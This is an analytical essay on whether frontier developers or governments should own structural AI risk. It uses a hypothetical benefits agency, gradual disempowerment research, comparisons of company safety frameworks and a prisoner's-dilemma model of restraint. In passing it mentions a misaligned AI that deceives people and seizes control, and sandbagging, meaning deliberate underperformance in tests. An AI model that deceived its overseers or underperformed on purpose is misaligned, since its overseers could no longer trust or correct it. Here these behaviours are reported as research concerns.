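# Who should be responsible for structural AI risk: frontier developers or governments

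## What structural AI risk is and what it means to own a risk

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that none of them intends or could prevent alone. Examples include competitive races between AI companies and the dependence of whole professions on a handful of AI systems. Such harms differ from misuse, in which somebody uses a system to cause harm, and from accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not want. Nobody has settled who should deal with them. The obvious candidates are governments and the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind named structural risks in its April 2025 safety plan but left them outside the plan's scope.

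In a hypothetical case, a state agency decides claims for food aid, health cover and unemployment pay. Caseloads rise faster than it can hire, so it licenses an AI assistant from a frontier developer. At first the assistant summarises each file and a caseworker decides. Its recommendations prove about as accurate as the caseworkers' own, so the agency lets it decide routine claims and keeps a team of reviewers to check a sample. A couple of budgets later, the legislature cuts the review team to save money. Few people object, since the reviewers rarely overturned anything. Over the following years, the remaining staff who knew the rules well retire or leave. Then a woman loses her home-care hours, asks why, and finds that nobody at the agency can tell whether the decision was right. The appeals office can run the assistant again, but it gets the same answer. The agency cannot go back to having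 caseworkers decide claims because it no longer employs people who know how.

Nothing malfunctioned and nobody broke a law. The assistant met the accuracy target in its contract, and each step was defensible. The human system it replaced was not good either. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food aid refusals in the United States are incorrect, and notes that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic.

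Parts of this story are already real. Florida lawmakers put an AI eligibility check for food aid into the state's 2027 budget, and New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on how people file unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Ho, Martin and colleagues, in an article on the American civil service, describe understaffed agencies experimenting with AI, one of which claims that its system taught itself the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. KFF Health News found lawmakers and former Social Security Administration employees worried that hastily adopted AI would replace experienced staff. The invented agency still goes further than some real ones. In Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a spokesperson for the Michigan department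 insists that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and use the software to flag discrepancies.

In 2013 Michigan deployed a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people by Magesh and colleagues' count. A report covered by the outlet Context puts the number at 40,000 for 2013 to 2015, and adds that 170,000 people in Rhode Island wrongly lost food aid after a new system was introduced there in 2016. A court or an engineer could in principle locate the error in those systems, but the invented agency has no faulty component to find.

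### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term comes from a short February 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that link too, with ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. This overlooks how a technology changes the situation in which everybody is acting, including what they stand to gain and what they fear from rivals.

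Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is Europe's railways before the First World War. According to one prominent account, the railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that the mechanism is possible.

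Someone who thinks about AI risk in terms of misuse wants to change the malicious user, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents wants a more careful engineer. In both cases, changing one person's behavior could reduce the risk a good deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. A more cautious director of the benefits agency, for example, would inherit the same caseload and budget, so the risk might change little. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

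They argued that AI and its environment influence each other. For example, if better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, both might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Their example of the environment changing how people build AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

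In a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that calling something an accident still leaves room for blame, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If he is right about how people hear the word, using it could lead them to assume that nobody is responsible before they have considered the question. In the Uber case, the engineers made a choice that somebody could fault, but they made it under pressures that anyone in their jobs would have faced. It seems better to read "structural" as a claim about what would lower the risk, and to leave open who is to blame.

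The category's boundaries are also loose. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up to the 2019 essay, structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and defining them as cases where structural causes are "especially important" leaves the edges vague. This is a problem if a company or government wants to use the category to assign responsibility, because a harm near the edge could be classified either way.

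### Gradual disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mostly about competition between firms and between states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) took structural thinking much further. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without force, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can give their citizens less attention.

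If AI does the work, the thinking and the administering, institutions have less reason to look after people. A government that draws its revenue from AI profits, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Competition drives the change, because firms and states that insist on human labour lose ground to those that don't. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, for instance when companies spend their new wealth on shaping policy. Kulveit and colleagues think this process, which they call gradual disempowerment, could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

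Structural AI risk differs from the better-known fear that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, will deceive people and then seize control. Developers could prevent that by building systems that do as they are told. Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that requires no adversary, in which every system may follow its local instructions faithfully while institutions drift away from what people want. They therefore hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

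The benefits agency shows a small part of the mechanism. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that bureaucracies stay tied to human needs partly because officials interpret rules with some discretion and can question orders. At the agency, the review team did this. It is less clear how far one can extrapolate from an office without reviewers to a civilisation without human influence, since the paper's evidence is historical and by analogy. Kulveit and colleagues note that the effect of human participation is hard to see because nobody has observed a society without it. They call for measurements that would show whether the process is under way, such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. The weaker claim, that removing people from an institution also removes a check on it, needs much less support.

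### What owning a risk involves

To own a risk is to have the duty to identify it, measure it, reduce it and answer for any harm it causes. Arkansas took on few of these duties when it adopted an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, told Axios that it had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half it employed nobody who could explain how the algorithm worked. If his account is accurate, the state neither identified nor measured the risk, and it answered for the harm only because it was sued.

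The next question is who should have these duties. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define responsibility by capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should address it) and causal influence (who allows the harm to happen by failing to act). In the benefits case, these criteria point to different actors.

Capability, which Saeri and colleagues describe as the specialised skills and resources the job takes, is split. The developer understands the model best. It could test the assistant on benefit claims before selling it, make it record reasons that an outsider can check, and warn customers against dropping review. But it can't see how many reviewers the agency still employs. If the agency runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own machines, as researchers did in Colorado to keep claimants'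 data private, the developer may see nothing at all.

The agency knows the rules and holds the records. It could try the assistant in a few small counties and watch for sudden drops in eligibility, as Amanda Renteria of the non-profit Code for America recommends. But its capability depends on its experienced staff, and it is losing them. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years, so the agency could not rebuild that skill in one budget cycle.

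Their own experiment suggests a further difficulty. With Colorado's labour department, they built an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers, and tested it in a randomised trial on real past claims. Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its output was better than the historical record. But adjudicators who used it worked no better or faster than a control group without it, though it may have made them more consistent with one another. An agency that relied on staff opinion and old records would have concluded that the tool worked. The trial showed otherwise because it had a control group, which requires people who can still do the job unaided. The invented agency has let those people go, so it can no longer find out how well its assistant performs.

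The legislature has money and the power to compel. It can pay for reviewers, guarantee an appeal to a human, and require developers to explain their products, which Axios reports they don't currently have to do. But it usually lacks technical skill. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest practical obstacle to domestic structural remedies was the shortage of resources and competence in regulatory bodies.

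The agency has the clearest obligation, because it makes the decision and owes the claimant a correct one with reasons. De Liban thinks state officials must either vet these tools properly or run their programmes with simpler technology. The developer owes the agency what the contract promises, but it never dealt with the woman who lost her care. Arguably, a company that profits from the sale and knows better than its customer how human review deteriorates should do more than the contract requires. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle that argument. The legislature has an obligation to the public as a whole, and voters can remove its members, but very few voters will notice when a review team is disbanded.

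Causal influence is the hardest to assign, partly because Saeri and colleagues define it in two ways. In their introduction, it belongs to whoever allows the harm to happen by failing to act. In their survey, it is the extent to which an actor "causes or contributes to the harms". By the survey definition, the developer, the agency and the legislature all have some, because each contributed. A strict reading of the introduction would look for an actor who could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. If the developer had refused the contract, the agency could have bought from a competitor. If the agency had kept its reviewers, it would have had to find the money elsewhere or let the backlog grow.

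The legislature comes closest, because it could have funded the posts. But much of the pressure came from outside the state. From next year, federal programmes such as Medicaid and food aid will impose stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often, and some agencies are handing the extra work to AI. Whether the harm counts as structural therefore depends on the scale. A willing legislature could prevent it within its own state, but no single legislature could prevent it across dozens of states that face the same workload and buy similar tools. In all of those states at once, fewer people will know how to decide a claim by hand.

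A division like this can end in what Saeri and colleagues call an accountability sink, in which so many actors share responsibility that none of them holds it. The developer can truthfully point to the agency's staffing, the agency to its budget, and the legislature to the accuracy figures in the developer's contract. The survey doesn't settle which ground should prevail, because its 272 experts gave one overall rating for responsibility instead of rating its three parts separately. They gave their highest ratings to both general-purpose developers and governance actors, but they may have rated developers highly for their skill and governments for their duty to act.

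## How developers' safety frameworks decide which risks are theirs

The experts in that survey put a good deal of responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose AI, but the companies have been more selective about which risks they take on. Their frontier safety frameworks list the severe risks each company tests its models for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four dangers, usually from the same short list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems.

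The benefits agency case fits none of these. Companies use different tests to decide which risks to list, and each test can be applied to both that case and gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind comes first because it has discussed structural risk by name.

### Google DeepMind's two definitions

That discussion is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan separate from Google DeepMind's safety framework. The plan explains how the company means to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

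The paper groups the routes to severe harm into four areas by what drives each. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid may overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture, and no single agent is at fault. The paper's co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay, and Rohin Shah, who made the forum comment about the word "structural".

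In the extended abstract, Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, where simply changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This test fits the benefits agency fairly well. A more diligent caseworker would not have saved the review team, and the assistant was already doing what its makers intended. But the test doesn't cover changes to a single organisation's behaviour. If one company sold all such assistants and could have prevented the harm by changing its terms of sale, the harm would still be structural on a literal reading, unless the company's chief executive counts as the one person.

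Later in the plan, Shah and colleagues define structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause lasts so long that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract it. Structural risks differ from misuse and misalignment because they are unintended, and from mistakes because they develop over a long period. Mistakes are limited to a short run of outputs during which the surrounding society stays roughly the same.

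The two definitions don't cover the same harms. If trading systems from several firms set off a market crash within minutes, the crash may pass the single-actor test because no change to any one of them would have stopped it, but it fails the later definition because nobody has time to counteract it. One man's slow withdrawal into conversations with an AI companion meets the later definition because it takes years and nobody intends it, but it fails the single-actor test because he could have prevented it himself.

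Shah and colleagues include companions of this kind among their examples for the later definition, but caution that the examples may or may not count as severe harm. For individuals, they also mention a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work, and difficulty knowing what to trust when most information comes from AI. For societies, they list a gradual loss of control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, citing *Gradual Disempowerment*. They also list misinformation and inequality that make democracies harder to run, surveillance that keeps dictatorships in place, and everyone relying on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, which could lock in its values. They add the possibility that AI systems are conscious and, at the global scale, deniable attacks that upset the balance between attack and defence.

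Another part of the plan gives reason to doubt the condition about time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate scientific research, including research on AI, and speed up progress so much that people have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. In that case, even a gradual loss of control might happen too fast for people to respond.

### Why the plan leaves structural risk out, and what it offers instead

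Shah and colleagues give several reasons for the exclusion. Structural risks are a much bigger category than the other three, and each often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. There is unlikely to be a single technical solution for most of them, and deciding what would count as a solution may take a broad political discussion. These reasons suggest that a developer can't address structural risks alone, but they don't show that it has no role.

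The plan also leaves out mistakes, for nearly the opposite reason: ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them unlikely. Shah and colleagues still list remedies for mistakes, including staged deployment and keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes. For structural risk they offer only better alignment techniques. If developers can train models towards any target, they argue, governments gain the means "to regulate models to fuzzy specifications". A legislature could, for instance, require that assistants avoid making their users dependent on them. No engineer could turn that into an exact rule, but a developer with good alignment techniques might still train a model to follow its spirit. This approach depends on somebody writing the specification, and it affects only what models do, so it would not bring back any reviewers at the benefits agency.

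Some of the plan's other work does extend beyond the model. To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues propose "societal readiness mitigations", which use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching security holes in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure's operators would presumably have to accept the patches, so this work also depends on institutions that Google DeepMind doesn't run. Needing outside cooperation was therefore not enough to exclude a problem. A more convincing difference is that patching is a defined task against a known kind of adversary, and nobody has a comparable list of tasks for preserving caseworkers' skills.

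The plan also includes an institutional remedy in its discussion of mistakes. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are more likely to cause severe harm in military settings, where competitive pressure may lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. As an example of a safeguard, they cite the affirmation by American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The pressure here is structural, and the remedy is a norm between states. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many real scenarios will mix their four risk areas, and they recommend combining the mitigations for each. This advice helps little when one of those areas is structural risk, because the plan offers almost no mitigations for it.

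They also observe that one can assess misalignment by examining the model itself, but assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the broader deployment context. For misuse, a developer can partly get around this by imagining an attacker and testing whether the model would help. But no test of the assistant would have revealed that a legislature was about to cut the review team.

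### OpenAI's five criteria

Frontier safety frameworks rely heavily on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to tracking "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". Its second version, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. An agency's loss of experienced staff is a change in the agency and doesn't correspond to any one model capability.

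According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI has not announced whether harms like those below meet these criteria, so the answers follow their ordinary meaning.

| Criterion | The benefits agency | Gradual disempowerment |
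|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Parts of the story are already real. | Arguably. The evidence is historical and by analogy. |
| Measurable | Not by testing the model. Staffing records and a trial with a control group could help. | Not by testing the model. The proposed measures describe society, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. |
| Severe | No, although it is grave for those who lose care. | Yes, if it ends as Kulveit and colleagues fear. |
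| Net new | Doubtful. Agencies wrongly refused claims long before they had AI assistants. | Probably. Nobody has observed a society that runs without human participation. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Partly. The agency can't easily recover the lost skills. | Yes, if the loss of influence is permanent. |

OpenAI's criterion about speed excludes fewer slow harms than one might expect. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them, so the criterion applies to the kind of outcome they could lead to. A slow process can qualify if people can't undo its result. The criterion does exclude slow harms that people could reverse with some difficulty, which probably include much of everyday dependence on AI.

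Measurability is the greater obstacle, at least while measuring means testing a model before release. Frameworks could also use signs of risk outside the model, such as the population that an AI system reaches or a rise in successful cyberattacks that use AI. Stelling and colleagues' study includes one criterion for such signs, on which six of the twelve companies scored 0%, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind scored highest with 50%, followed by Meta with 25%, although a summary elsewhere in the study calls Meta the only company that monitors risk outside its models.

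In April 2025, OpenAI introduced "Research Categories" for areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all its criteria, and said it was developing threat models and evaluations for them. The first were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. Each again refers to something a model might do or help someone do. Gradual disempowerment was not included, though it also lacks good evaluations and so would seem a natural candidate.

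OpenAI was apparently still using the April 2025 version in September 2026. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, used the framework to designate Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. A few months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match new rules in California and the European Union. The company described the older document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

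OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, as its models approach or cross thresholds first outlined there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The accompanying changes include stronger monitoring during development, earlier alignment and security safeguards, and more computing power for studying how its systems reason. These changes address what OpenAI's own systems might do, and none would bring slow social harms into the framework's scope.

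### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse, including influence operations.

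These measures cover less than the word "persuasion" suggests. Investigators look for people who run influence operations, and the restrictions apply to campaigners and lobbyists. Neither would address a gradual change in what millions of people believe because they all consult the same assistant. The Model Spec comes closer to doing so, since it shapes ordinary conversations. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, the latest revision makes human agency one of five core values and expects models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. Even if they did, they would only be following a rule of good conduct in each conversation, and somebody would still have to measure how dependent people had become overall.

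Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four domains they looked for: cyberoffence, weapons, manipulation, and machine-learning research by AI. It also covers loss of control in more detail than most, with two threshold levels for instrumental reasoning, a capability it associates with misalignment.

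However, coverage of manipulation doesn't extend to every way AI could change people's opinions. In the April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues classify persuasion as misuse and describe bad actors who use cheaper or better political persuasion to destabilise democracies. They also note that political institutions may need to adapt. But they classify the worry about everyone taking moral advice from the same assistant as a structural risk, a category they leave out. Both processes could change a society's values on a large scale. The plan distinguishes them by whether somebody intends the harm, which is unlikely when the harm is slow and diffuse.

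Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 50% for covering the risks known from the literature, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind 75% each. They criticised Anthropic for poorly explaining why it had prioritised some risks and not others, such as cyber operations. They scored version 2.2, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which moved away from commitments to pause development unilaterally.

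### How well companies explain what they leave out

Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the 12 companies on every criterion, using marks of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored three of the study's four dimensions, a second scored the fourth, and two others reviewed every score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The table shows the scores on four criteria that relate to who takes responsibility for a risk.

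| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Watches indicators outside the model | Names an owner for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
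| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A company could score well on exclusions either by covering every listed risk and breaking loss of control down into parts, or by giving strong reasons for each omission, based on the scientific literature, published threat modelling or review by named outsiders. The median score is 10%. OpenAI scored highest because it publishes its criteria for including risks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why the excluded categories fail to meet them. Cohere said it left out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because research on them is too immature and often lacks clear threat models. The same reasoning would exclude gradual disempowerment.

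Some of these marks deserve caution. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Google DeepMind's 10% for exclusions is also hard to reconcile with their finding that it is the only company to cover all four domains and break down loss of control, which is close to what the first route requires. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They marked only what companies commit to in writing, so a company with good unpublished practices would score poorly.

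The main limitation for structural risk is the checklist, which names cybersecurity, weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through autonomous AI research. A company could therefore earn full marks without mentioning dependence or gradual disempowerment. Stelling and colleagues also read only the frameworks, so Google DeepMind got no credit for the reasons in its separate plan. The low marks show that companies explain omissions poorly even for risks that specialists already expect them to cover.

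The frameworks also give companies few ways to add new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% on having a pre-release process to look for unknown risks. Companies do a little better after release, and Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with being willing to add entirely new risk domains in response to events outside its models. Even when a framework covers a risk, the company may not make anyone responsible for it. In the last column of the table, Google DeepMind scored 0% and OpenAI 10% on naming someone responsible for each risk they track.

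Some frameworks do mention competitive races, but as a reason to soften the company's own commitments. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. They found that Google DeepMind has made some of its mitigations depend on the whole industry adopting them. This is understandable for a single firm, but if all firms do it, they face a collective-action problem in which each would gain from general restraint but none wants to go first.

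### A similar line from outside the industry

Some academics draw a similar line, so business interest may not be the only reason companies leave out structural risks. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework for India unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name, counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. This rule puts some misuse on the developer's side, such as malicious deepfakes, which *ASTRA* blames on missing safeguards. But it excludes cognitive atrophy, labour market disruption and digital addiction as systemic problems that technical iteration alone cannot solve, even though it counts some of these among the most existential threats from AI.

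Aggarwal and colleagues define safety risks as those a new version could conceivably mitigate, but they dismiss systemic risks because a new version could not solve them alone. The first test is much easier to meet, so their definition covers more risks than they allow. For example, a new version of a companion app could conceivably be less addictive if it ended conversations sooner. At the benefits agency, a new version of the assistant that recorded its reasons would have given the appeals office something to check, but it would not have replaced the staff who knew the rules. The harm at the agency therefore meets the first test and fails the second.

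### The safety team and the rest of the company

Google DeepMind's plan is a paper about technical safety, and a technical team may reasonably leave some subjects to its colleagues. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post that accompanied the plan, presents the work as a complement to the company's other research on responsibility, such as research on harmful content, bias and transparency. The post describes an AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. The post also mentions discussions with policymakers and calls a coordinated international approach to governance critical.

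Some of the company's researchers were studying structural questions directly. For its examples of AI companions and of shared reliance on one moral adviser, the plan cites a 2024 study of advanced AI assistants led by Iason Gabriel, an ethics researcher at Google DeepMind. So the company had identified these harms, which is the first duty of ownership. Ownership also requires measuring them, reducing them and answering for them, and neither the plan nor the post assigns those duties to a team. Shah and colleagues leave developing approaches to "future work" without saying who would do it.

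It is harder to tell which team does what at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, the five criteria limited the team's remit to capabilities, and OpenAI had already switched to handling persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and its misuse investigators.

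## The case for leaving structural risk to governments

Companies' omissions would matter less if structural risk were governments' responsibility anyway. According to the division-of-labour argument, developers should handle risks that technical fixes can reduce, and governments should handle those that need new rules or institutions, including structural risks. Google DeepMind's reasoning is similar. Four independent arguments, about legitimacy, collective action, tools and specialisation, support this division.

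### Legitimacy

If AI could do most jobs, a society might reserve some of them for people. It might instead let AI take the jobs and share out the profits, or require humans only where one person has power over another, as in courts and benefits offices. No experiment can show which of these is right, because people want different things from work and from their institutions. Democracies settle such disagreements through governments that voters can remove. Nobody elected the companies that make AI assistants, and many of the people affected are not their customers, such as someone who loses home-care hours when an assistant decides their claim.

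People inside the industry make this argument too. In a statement collected in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the company wants democratic processes, not individual labs, to decide the pace of progress, and that he strongly agrees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Responding to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position has a large stake in which rules a country adopts.

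The best reply to the legitimacy argument is that developers can have a duty to act without having the right to set the goal. A factory owner has no mandate to decide how clean a town's air should be, but the town can still expect the owner to measure and report the factory's emissions. A developer also can't stay neutral by waiting for a vote. The company that built the benefits assistant had to decide whether it could refuse a claim without a caseworker's approval, and either choice would have affected how much authority people kept. So the legitimacy argument justifies giving governments the final say, but it doesn't excuse developers from measuring and disclosing what their products do.

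Governments can also use their authority to weaken human control. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories alleged that officials at the US Department of War were pressing AI companies to give up ethical limits on military AI. They claimed the officials did this by making each company fear that the other would give in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) approvingly quotes an AI start-up founder who complained that Amodei had devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Voters can replace bad officials, so this doesn't defeat the argument, but it suggests that companies should keep some limits of their own.

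### Collective action

Even developers that agree with the voters may not act on that view, because restraint can lose them customers. Suppose two developers, A and B, sell assistants like the one at the benefits agency. Each can limit unsupervised delegation, for instance by requiring a person to approve every refusal, or let customers turn off that requirement. Limits make the product slower and more expensive to use. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B faces the same ones.

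| A's choice | If B limits | If B doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3 | 0 |
| A doesn't limit, no fine | 4 | 1 |
| A doesn't limit, fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a fine, not limiting earns A 4 instead of 3 if B limits, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. A is therefore better off not limiting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies.

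A regulator could change these payoffs by fining any developer that doesn't limit. If the fine is F and B limits, A earns 3 by limiting and 4 − F by not limiting. If B doesn't limit, A earns 0 by limiting and 1 − F by not limiting. Limiting earns A more in both cases if F is greater than 1. With a fine of 2, both developers limit and earn 3, and neither is fined. The threat of a fine makes the companies better off, so a company can sincerely ask a government to regulate it while declining to limit first.

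The fine works only if the regulator can tell which developers limit delegation. It can't wait for the harm, which may take years to appear, or rely on the contract, since a customer may keep a nominal human reviewer who approves hundreds of decisions an hour. If the regulator catches only a share p of the developers that don't limit delegation, the expected fine is pF, so F must exceed 1/p. A regulator that catches half needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10. If it also wrongly fines a share q of the developers that do limit delegation, F must exceed 1/(p − q). When the regulator can't tell the two groups apart, p equals q and no fine is large enough.

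Developers might also cooperate without a regulator. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, studied when they would in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They took a broader view of a company's job than the division-of-labour argument does. They counted work on structural risks, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions, as part of responsible development, alongside safety and security. They expected competition to make companies do too little of this work, but thought companies had reason to solve the problem together, since each would gain if all of them showed restraint.

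In their model, a company cooperates when its expected payoff from cooperating is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. Five things make this more likely:

- confidence that the other company will cooperate
- a high payoff when both cooperate
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that defects alone
- a bad result when both defect

In the example above, if A thinks B will limit with probability p, limiting earns A 3p on average, while not limiting earns 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Limiting is worse by 1 even if A is certain that B will limit, so the payoffs have to change. Suppose customers come to value supervised assistants, and the payoff when both developers limit rises from 3 to 5. Limiting then earns 5p, which is more than 3p + 1 when p is above one half. A's best choice now depends on how confident it is that B will limit, so anything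 that shows A what B is doing can help.

Repeated interaction also makes mutual limits easier to sustain, as Askell and colleagues note. With the original payoffs, a developer that breaks a mutual limit gains 1 in that round. If its rival responds by never limiting again, the developer loses 2 in every later round. Limiting is therefore better for any developer that values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make AI development more like a one-time game, because a company that gets far enough ahead has little retaliation to fear. They also assume that being first is worth a good deal, and acknowledge that in many markets it isn't.

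The real examples that Askell and colleagues give favour having a regulator in the background. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects plants and spreads good practice. Experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. They make a similar point about drug companies, which also gain by being first but find safety failures expensive because of regulation, liability and the market.

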